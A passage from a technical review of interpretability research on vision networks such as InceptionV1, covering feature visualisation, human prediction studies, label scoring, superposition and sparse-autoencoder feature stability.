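The drawings also showed limits to the label. Barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations, and the team saw similar fragility in the second layer's Gabor units. The curve units also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve. The team lists several possible explanations for this but favours none. There are also two large gaps in the orientations the curve units cover, which the team attributes partly to other units that respond to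 curves in two orientations.

One layer later, in mixed4a, unit 406 responds to upward-facing curves and also to curves at two other angles, which is harder to explain. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team thinks of it as a detector of tilted circles. If they had tested it only with drawn curves, they would probably have classified it as a curve detector.

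## How well pictures of a unit predict its behaviour

Testing ten curve detectors thoroughly took months. For most other units beyond InceptionV1's first layer, the label depends largely on the feature visualisation and the photographs that excite the unit most. Several groups have studied how much such pictures reveal about a unit, some with mathematical arguments and others by asking people to predict its response to new images.

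### How a program makes a visualisation

At each step from the initial noise, the program calculates how the unit's response would change with each pixel, then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the response:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $a_k$ is the response of unit $k$ and $\eta$ sets the step size. The gradient pictures of Harris and colleagues show the result of one such calculation, whereas a visualisation needs many.

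Optimising an image only to excite a unit tends to produce a noisy image that means little to a person. Designers therefore add regularisation, rules that favour images with more natural structure. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, mention randomly shifting and rotating the image during optimisation. A pattern then survives only if it still excites the unit after a small change of position or angle.

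Randomly shifting the image during optimisation can distort the fine patterns that early units detect. For example, a row of weights −1, 2, −1 responds most strongly to a bright pixel between two dark ones. Suppose the program maximises the response at one position while shifting the image by −1, 0 or +1 pixels at random. If we ignore rectification, it is optimising for the average of three shifted copies of the weights, which is −1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3, −1/3. The resulting image has two bright pixels with a neutral one between them, instead of the single bright pixel that the unit responds to most strongly.

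The choice of target also matters. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, maximised a unit's average response over all positions, before rectification. For a first-layer filter on one channel, this average is approximately

$$b_k+\bar{x}\sum_{u,v}w_k(u,v)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean brightness of the image. If the weights of a centre-surround filter add up to zero, its average response is the same for every image, and the program has nothing to maximise. Units in later layers avoid this problem because the rectification before them makes their average depend on the pattern.

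The fully optimised images excited units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation at the level of response that photographs produce, the images had much less colour contrast and hardly any recognisable features. The clear pictures in published taxonomies may therefore show what a unit does at levels of response that ordinary images never produce.

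### What the extremes leave out

A visualisation can miss a feature that produces, say, 70% of the maximum response. To find what inhibits the unit, a program can run the optimisation in reverse and look for the image with the lowest response. But even both extremes together leave most of the unit's behaviour open. Consider two units that compare the brightness $c$ of a spot with the brightness $r$ of the ring around it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

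$$f_1=0.9\,c+0.1\,(1-r)\qquad f_2=0.1\,c+0.9\,(1-r)$$

| Image | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| White spot, black ring | 1 | 1 |
| Black spot, white ring | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform white | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Uniform black | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first unit is almost a plain brightness detector, and the second mainly detects a dark surround. Yet the two have the same maximal image and the same minimal image, and anyone who saw these would call both on-centre.

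Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove that the problem is general. They assume that someone knows exactly which images produce the highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. The person must then predict the response $f(x)$ to a new image. Guessing halfway between the extremes always gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

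No method can guarantee better predictions for neural networks in general. For any method and any network, there is another network with the same two extreme images for which the method's largest error is at least half the range. No method can reliably tell whether a response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum, either. The same is true for weighted sums of more than one input, as in the spot-and-ring example. Reliable prediction is possible for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. If the response is known to change slowly enough with the image, it is at least possible to tell which extreme it is closer to.

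This worst-case result proves that a misleading unit can exist but does not estimate how often training produces one. People who look at visualisations also know something about photographs and networks, so they may still be good at predicting how units in trained networks behave.

### Whether photographs activate the same units

Geirhos and colleagues also checked a real network, InceptionV1. They took visualisations of its final units, each of which represents one ImageNet category, and fed these images back through the network. If the picture for "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. At each layer they measured the similarity between two patterns of activity with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. They then rescaled the results:

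$$s=\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ compares a visualisation with photographs of its category, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs within a category, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ compares photographs from different categories. A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its category as much as they resemble each other.

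For roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to zero. In these layers, the activations for a cat visualisation resembled those for a cat photograph no more than the activations for an aeroplane photograph did. The score rose only in the last third.

The low scores in the earliest layers are weak evidence about the families of early filters. The visualisations were of final units, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture of a category may differ from photographs in its edges and colours. Two photographs of cats probably also share few edges that other photographs lack, so there would be little similarity to detect. A fairer check for a unit in conv2d2 would compare its own visualisation with the photographs that excite it most, to see whether both activate the same units in conv2d0 and conv2d1.

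Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its visualisations show arbitrary pictures while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues were the first to measure how well people can use visualisations to predict a unit's responses. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that produced its lowest responses. They then had to decide which of two new photographs would excite the unit more, a choice they would get right 50% of the time by guessing. One photograph came from the top of the unit's range of responses and the other from the bottom, so the choice was as easy as possible.

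The first experiment had 10 participants and 45 units, and the second had 23 participants and 80 units. The ranges are two standard errors.

| Pictures shown | Visualisations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine maximal and nine minimal | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second experiment: nine maximal and nine minimal | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second experiment: one maximal | about 65% | 73 ± 4% |

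Participants scored close to chance without any pictures, so the visualisations clearly helped. Photographs helped more, and participants who saw them answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. In the second experiment, the 10 participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than the 13 who did not.

With visualisations, participants were correct 82% of the time in one experiment but 72% in another with the same arrangement, which suggests that the result depends considerably on the units and the participants. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, they knew it in 64% of cases in the first experiment and 44% in the second. With a single maximal image, the usual illustration for a unit, they knew it in about 30%.

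The experiments covered the layers from mixed3a to mixed5b, so they left out the first three layers of the hand-made taxonomy. Ten of the 45 units in the first experiment were in mixed3a and mixed3b. Borowski and colleagues had expected low layers to be easy, but participants found mixed3a slightly harder than most layers. One of its units distinguished horizontal from vertical stripes. The stripes were obvious in the photographs but surprisingly unclear in the visualisations, where their direction seemed random. Borowski and colleagues suspect that the optimisation settings caused this, including a rule that makes the nine images differ. Seven of the ten participants still chose correctly with the visualisations, compared with eight with the photographs.

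### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Photographs might have an unfair advantage in that task. If a unit detects dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will show whole dogs, and participants could choose the right photograph without knowing which part matters. Supporters of visualisation argue that an optimised image isolates the feature that causes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering parts of a photograph.

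Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit, each with a square patch in a different place, and chose the copy that excited the unit more. A program placed one patch where it reduced the response most and the other where it reduced it least. The experiment used 18 units of InceptionV1, 323 online workers and two of the researchers. To help them choose, different groups of workers were given visualisations, photographs, a mixture of both, photographs blurred except for the important part, or nothing.

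Accuracy was about 68% with visualisations, 66–67% with the other kinds of picture and 60% with no pictures. Always choosing the copy whose patch hid the less varied area, regardless of the unit, gave 63% accuracy. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, so lack of effort cannot explain the low scores. The visualisations helped, but there was no sign that they isolated the cause better than photographs did.

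Four of the 18 units were in the early layers, two in mixed3a and two in mixed3b. Participants scored clearly below chance on one of the mixed3b units, which suggests that something consistently misled them. But this kind of test is not well suited to early units, because each patch covered 16% of the image and the response was averaged over all positions. A unit that detects small colour spots or textures may respond to its pattern in many places at once, so participants had to judge which large area contained more of it.

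### Larger models and less extreme photographs

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task of choosing between two photographs, using units from nine models, to find out whether larger models or larger training sets make units easier to understand. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers tested 767 units and recorded over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 online workers. About 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

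Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every model, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. ConvNeXt, whose depthwise kernels fall into recognisable shapes, did slightly worse. A recognisable kernel evidently does not guarantee that people can easily predict the unit's behaviour, which makes sense if the kernel's meaning depends on its input channel.

Zimmermann and colleagues excluded the very first convolutional layers because researchers can inspect those filters directly. Among the remaining layers, a layer's depth mostly did not predict how well people did. The exceptions were two models trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, whose later layers were easier to interpret than their early ones.

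The scores depended heavily on using extreme photographs. For two of the models, the team also tested less extreme pairs, starting with photographs around the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as a guide and fell almost to chance with visualisations. For pairs around the 95th and 85th percentiles, the team tested only photographs as guides, and accuracy fell further. Units that were easy in the original task were not necessarily easy with less extreme pairs.

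The distribution of responses had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme responses. This counts against one possible defence, that strong and moderate responses have different causes and so pictures of the first could not explain the second. For early filters, the result is a reason not to infer too much from a few striking examples. The weak responses of curve detector 379, for example, were the hardest to explain.

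The team estimated that testing InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduces an automated score that correlates well with the human results. A workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that a further experiment with human participants confirmed the score's predictive power.

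The score could show which early families are easy to recognise from pictures, but not whether their names are right, because a participant can match one striped image to another without deciding whether the unit detects texture, orientation or contrast.

### A picture as a name

The researchers who sorted InceptionV1's units can reply to much of this criticism that they use a visualisation only as a name for a unit, and base its label on other evidence as well, including the weights. The participants in these experiments did not see the weights, so their accuracy of 82% or 68% does not measure how many of the labels are correct.

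This defence works well for the black-and-white detectors and complex Gabor units, whose wiring explains their behaviour. It is weaker for the many units that received only a few minutes of attention, because the picture may have had more influence on the choice of family. A family name, unlike a number such as "Unit 409", also implies how a unit behaves. "Colour centre-surround" implies that the middle and the ring have opposite effects, but one unit that looked like this in a gradient picture failed the test for it.

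Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and advise combining them with other methods. Adding photographs may not be enough, since photographs and visualisations together did no better than either alone in the experiment with covered patches.

### Scoring the label itself

A person who predicts a unit's responses well from pictures may still describe the unit badly in words. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring a verbal label against a unit's responses. The most common method is to show people the images that excite the unit most and ask whether the label fits them. According to the paper, this measures only recall, the share of strong responses that the label covers. Precision is the share of label-matching images that excite the unit. Intersection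 over union (IoU), the score that Network Dissection uses, divides the number of images that both match the label and excite the unit by the number that do at least one of these.

Suppose a unit responds strongly to 100 patches out of 10,000, and these are exactly the patches with a red spot on cyan:

| Label | Patches it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small red spot on cyan | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
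| Red spot on cyan | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Someone who sees only the 100 patches that activate a unit most strongly will find "red" as good a label as "red spot on cyan". To rule out "red", they would also need to see red patches that don't activate the unit. Readers who check a taxonomy by looking at the photographs that activate each unit most have the same problem. For centre-surround units, the patches they don't see are the ones without a contrasting ring.

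Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the scoring methods. The Missing Labels Test removes half of a correct concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. A reliable score must pass both tests, but a score that passes may still be unreliable.

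Network Dissection's scoring rule therefore passes. The same rule could give the InceptionV1 families the repeatable score they lack if its list of concepts included oriented edges and colour contrasts. Correlation might suit early filters even better than IoU, because it uses every level of response, while IoU counts only whether the response exceeds a threshold.

Other recent work scores units in later layers or other architectures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces automated measures of how clear a unit's examples are and whether they contain several distinct meanings, and compares these measures with human judgements. Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to predict where a feature would respond in a new image and to describe the feature. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants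 for six vision transformers, which process images without the usual convolutional layers. The models ranked similarly on the two tasks, so at least in these models, people tend to be able to describe the features they can locate.

### Agreement between labellers

None of these studies reports how often people assign the same label to an early filter. The nearest evidence concerns other judgements, such as how intuitive people find a unit's visualisations. Borowski and colleagues asked participants to rate this for three units, including one in mixed3a that other researchers had picked out as easy to interpret. The average rating was neutral, but individual ratings varied greatly.

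In the experiment with covered patches, Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement between participants' choices with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The values were at most 0.40, which corresponds to the same choice in 70% of cases when two options are equally popular. Participants who saw only visualisations were relatively inconsistent. All this was measured on choices between images, though, and agreement might have been higher or lower if participants had been naming units.

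*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used a task closer to labelling. Four people and two AI models wrote short descriptions of 100 features without being told which method had produced the pictures, and a program measured how similar the descriptions were. But the features came from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of learned features, and the study compared ways of making pictures, not types of early filter.

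A study of early filters would need to correct agreement between people for chance, as kappa does. About 5% of the units in mixed3b belong to the colour centre-surround family. Two people who each picked 5% of the layer at random would agree on about 90% of the units, almost always because both had left the unit out.

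## Units that respond to several features

A family name such as "curve detector" works only if a unit responds to one feature, but some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several. Unit 44 of conv2d1, the second layer of InceptionV1, responds to brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges, and Olah and colleagues could not place it in any family. More careful testing will not produce a single name that fits such a unit, so some researchers instead train a program to find a larger set of features, each a combination of units, and label those.

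### Three features in two units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks and showed that a network can also compute with features stored this way. For trained image networks, superposition remains a hypothesis, though a widely accepted one.

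Suppose two units have to carry three features:

| Content of the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1 | 0 |
| Colour border | 0 | 1 |
| Brightness gradient | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Edge at strength 0.6 and colour border at strength 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Someone who looked only at the strongest responses of unit 2 would call it a colour-border detector and miss the gradients. Together, however, the two units distinguish all three features when they occur one at a time. A later unit could detect the gradient by computing

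$$\max(0,\;3a_1+4a_2-4)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two responses. This gives 1 for the gradient and 0 for the edge or the colour border. The threshold has a cost, because a gradient at half strength also gives 0. The last row of the table shows a more basic limit. An edge and a colour border together can look exactly like a gradient, so superposition works well only if the features rarely occur together.

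### Training a sparse autoencoder on a convolutional layer

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the units' activity. At each image position, a convolutional layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit, and each list is one training example. In conv2d2 the list has 192 numbers. If $x$ is the list, the autoencoder computes the strength $f_i$ of each feature and rebuilds the list from the features:

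$$f_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+c_i)\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

The weights $w_i$ and the constant $c_i$ detect feature $i$. The direction $d_i$ specifies how much of each unit's activity the feature accounts for, and $b$ is a constant list. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. The experimenter chooses $\lambda$, which sets the balance between them. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i\rVert$ because training could otherwise halve every $f_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

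*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the penalty as a competition in which a feature keeps its strength only if it contributes to the reconstruction. In the two-unit example, the activity (0.6, 0.8) could be a gradient at strength 1, with a penalty of 1, or an edge at 0.6 and a colour border at 0.8, with a penalty of 1.4. Both descriptions reproduce the activity exactly, so the penalty favours the gradient, even when the image contains the edge and the colour border.

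The autoencoder receives no information about neighbouring positions, so it cannot compare a spot with the ring around it. It can find a centre-surround feature only if the activations of the layer's units at a single position already encode that comparison.

### New curve detectors and divided units

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that Olah and colleagues had sorted by hand. For mixed3a and mixed3b, she used only one branch of each layer, a group of units with the same kernel size.

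| Layer | Units used | Features per unit | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph and trained on 5 billion lists of activity. Most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce little activity, so she picked strongly active positions more often. This saves computation, but it probably makes the features fit strong responses better than weak ones.

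The clearest result concerns curves. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b do not cover every orientation, and some of the learned features respond to curves at the missing orientations. Gorton confirmed this by testing the features on drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as earlier researchers had done with the units. So the network represents those curves, but no single unit is dedicated to them. Gorton shows a selection of these features but does not give their total number.

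The autoencoder also divides some units that had seemed to do several things into separate features. Unit 44 of conv2d1 separates into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Unit 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries more strongly when one side is fur, separates into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector, both in the same orientation.

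Unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder produced a separate feature for each orientation, but also a third that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. In these, the maximum response of the third feature fell and those of the other two rose.

This fits her explanation, but the penalty would push training towards the split anyway. Suppose every curve in either orientation activates unit 359 at strength 1 and, also at strength 1, a group of units specific to its orientation. A dictionary with separate features for unit 359 and for each group needs two features per curve, which add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A dictionary with one feature per orientation needs only one feature per curve, which adds $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.41$. A stronger penalty therefore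 pushes training towards single curves, even if later layers use the double curve as one feature. A response to several curves can be meaningful, as in the mixed4a unit that seems to detect tilted circles.

Gorton mentions colour contrast only as one part of unit 44, and she reports no centre-surround features. Her results therefore don't show whether each unit in the colour centre-surround family responds to one feature or several. She calls the work a very early report and gives examples she believes are representative, without counting systematically. She doesn't report how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct the network's activity, or how well the network classifies images when the reconstructed activity replaces the original.

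Using single branches also hides some features. When Gorton later trained on the whole of mixed3b, no feature had more than about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and many features were spread over several branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the problem affects her main result less than it would a survey of the layer. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends the analysis and reports features spread across layers.

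### Grouping features by rotation

A sparse autoencoder finds features but does not sort them into families. Gorton (2024) automated part of the sorting in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* by testing how features change when the image rotates. Two curve detectors for different orientations may share no units, but rotating the image turns one curve into the other.

She turned each photograph to 16 angles, 22.5° apart, and added a mirror image at each angle, which makes 32 versions. The model, called a group crosscoder, reads the activity of mixed3b at one position in the original photograph and predicts the activity at the matching position in all 32 versions. Each feature's direction therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version. To rotate a feature, the program only has to rearrange its blocks, and it scores the similarity of two features as

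$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\,\cos\big(d_i,\;g(d_j)\big)$$

where $g$ runs over the 32 rotations and reflections. Two curve detectors with the same shape but different angles get a score close to 1.

Gorton then used UMAP to plot the features in two dimensions, with similar features near one another. They formed clusters that largely match the hand-made families. One cluster, "divots and corners", runs gradually from angular shapes to curved ones, so at least this family covers a continuous range. An ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same layer gave families with much less distinct boundaries.

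That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new model. For the ordinary autoencoder, Gorton measured plain cosine similarity, which can make the same curve at two angles look unrelated, so the clearer clusters may come from the rotation-aware score alone. She had previously tried a similar score on an ordinary autoencoder's features but doesn't include the results. A person still has to find the clusters on the map and name them, and she reports no measure of how well the clusters match the earlier families.

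The blocks also show a feature's symmetry. A line feature repeats after 180°, while a curve feature repeats only after a full turn. A perfectly round centre-surround feature would have 32 identical blocks, so comparing them would directly test whether it has a preferred orientation. But a detector for uniform colour would also have identical blocks. Gorton suggests extending the method by rotating the hue. A red-on-cyan feature would then repeat only after the hue had gone full circle, while a feature that detects any colour would hardly change. She has published the block comparison only for three features, ranging from curved to straight.

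### Different features from a different start

Learned features would be a poor basis for a taxonomy if each training run produced different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether this happens in autoencoders trained on language models. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired features across the two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the detecting weights and the directions. Only 42% of the features were shared. With 131,000 features on a larger model, 30% were shared.

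Additional runs found more features, but the list remained incomplete. Across nine runs, about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other. The overlap between runs decreased with larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. It was also larger for autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, like Gorton's, than for TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Gorton's dictionaries are also small, so they may be more stable than the dictionaries in these runs, but she did not repeat the training with different starting weights.

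Vision models have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on several image models, including DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. They paired features from different runs and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. For DINOv2 the average was 0.54 with TopK and 0.71 with the penalty. They take a value near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the features recur and half are new, although the same average could arise if every feature changed moderately. They seem to have used activity from late in the networks. Their ConvNeXt data, for example, come from a 7×7 grid of positions, which this network reaches only in its last stage.

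To fix this, they built each feature from real activity. They divided the activity into clusters with k-means and required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, allowing a small deviation. This raised the average cosine to 0.93.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the method is stable because every run starts with the same cluster centres as its features, so two runs agree perfectly before training begins. The table gives their results for DINOv2 on photographs of rabbits. The distance is the average of one minus the cosine, so a lower value means closer agreement.

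| Autoencoder | Starting features | Distance between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0.243 |
| Ordinary | Same cluster centres | 0.068 |

With the same starting features, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one. In an experiment on a language model, Brzozowski and Chung also gave the archetypal version a different random start in each run. Its runs became more alike during training, but only about half as fast as the ordinary version's. The image experiment covers one category and one set of training options, which is enough to cast doubt on the archetypal autoencoder as a remedy but not to measure how stable image features are in general.

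Brzozowski and Chung also found that the measure can exaggerate agreement. If all the activity shares a large average component, features that lie close to the data will point in similar directions whatever they represent. The cluster centres in DINOv2 had an average cosine of 0.298 with one another, which fell to about zero after they subtracted the mean. InceptionV1's units never output less than zero, so a stability test on its early layers would need the same correction.

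### How much the instability matters

Features that fail to recur may be less important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. Removing unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity.

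The unstable features differed individually between runs, but together they covered much the same range of activity in every run. Similarly, in the earlier example, two bar detectors carry the same information as their sum and difference, even though one of the latter is a centre-surround filter. The sparsity penalty often favours one of the possible sets of features. When it doesn't, one run could produce a centre-surround feature and another run two oriented features from the same activity.

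Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that we should expect some disagreement between dictionaries when features form a continuum. A curve can have any orientation, so one dictionary might have detectors at 0°, 30° and 60° and another at 15°, 45° and 75°, and both would be valid descriptions. Their evidence comes from language models and artificial data, but the argument applies well to curves.

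The same argument makes the number of curve detectors less meaningful. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the autoencoders could keep reducing the loss by dividing the circle into smaller arcs, up to dozens of features. When the points also varied in strength, which they consider more realistic, the gains stopped at about two features per dimension. In an autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b, a meaningful fraction of features had a nearly identical neighbour, though these may be duplicates. The new curve detectors show that the network represents the missing orientations, but their number may depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

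Other researchers are trying to make features more reproducible or to identify the unreliable ones. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) required the inner product of each feature's detecting weights and its direction to be 1, which increased agreement between runs on language models. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six statistics from a single run predict which features will reappear in other runs. The statistics rank a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. If this also works for image networks, researchers compiling a taxonomy could flag doubtful features without dozens of training runs.

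None of these replies shows that the labels are correct. Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of each feature's response, which is better than looking only at the strongest, but she tested only the curve features with drawn stimuli. A convincing label also does not guarantee that a feature will recur. One of the features that Paulo and Belrose could not match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, obtained plausible descriptions of features even in language models with random weights.

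### First-layer filters and later units

Superposition has little effect on the labels in conv2d0 because the weights can be read directly. If a filter combined stripes with a patch of colour, both would be visible in a picture of its weights, without a learned dictionary of features. An autoencoder could still show whether units work together, for instance whether some of the nine or so unclassified units jointly represent a recognisable feature.

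The problem is harder to avoid from the second layer on, as unit 44 shows. It also affects explanations based on the connections between units. If one of the colour units that inhibit the black-and-white detector in mixed3a also responded to brightness gradients, those gradients would inhibit the detector too, and the detector's label would omit this.

Depthwise kernels keep their spatial label, but if the input channel carries both curves and fur, the kernel's output is polysemantic as well.

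A useful test for the colour centre-surround units would be to train several autoencoders on all of conv2d2, each from a different initialisation, and present spots and rings of colour to the features that recur across them. Until someone does this, the published shares for this family count only units and don't indicate what fraction of each layer's features are centre-surround. A fraction counted from an autoencoder's dictionary could also change with the dictionary's size.
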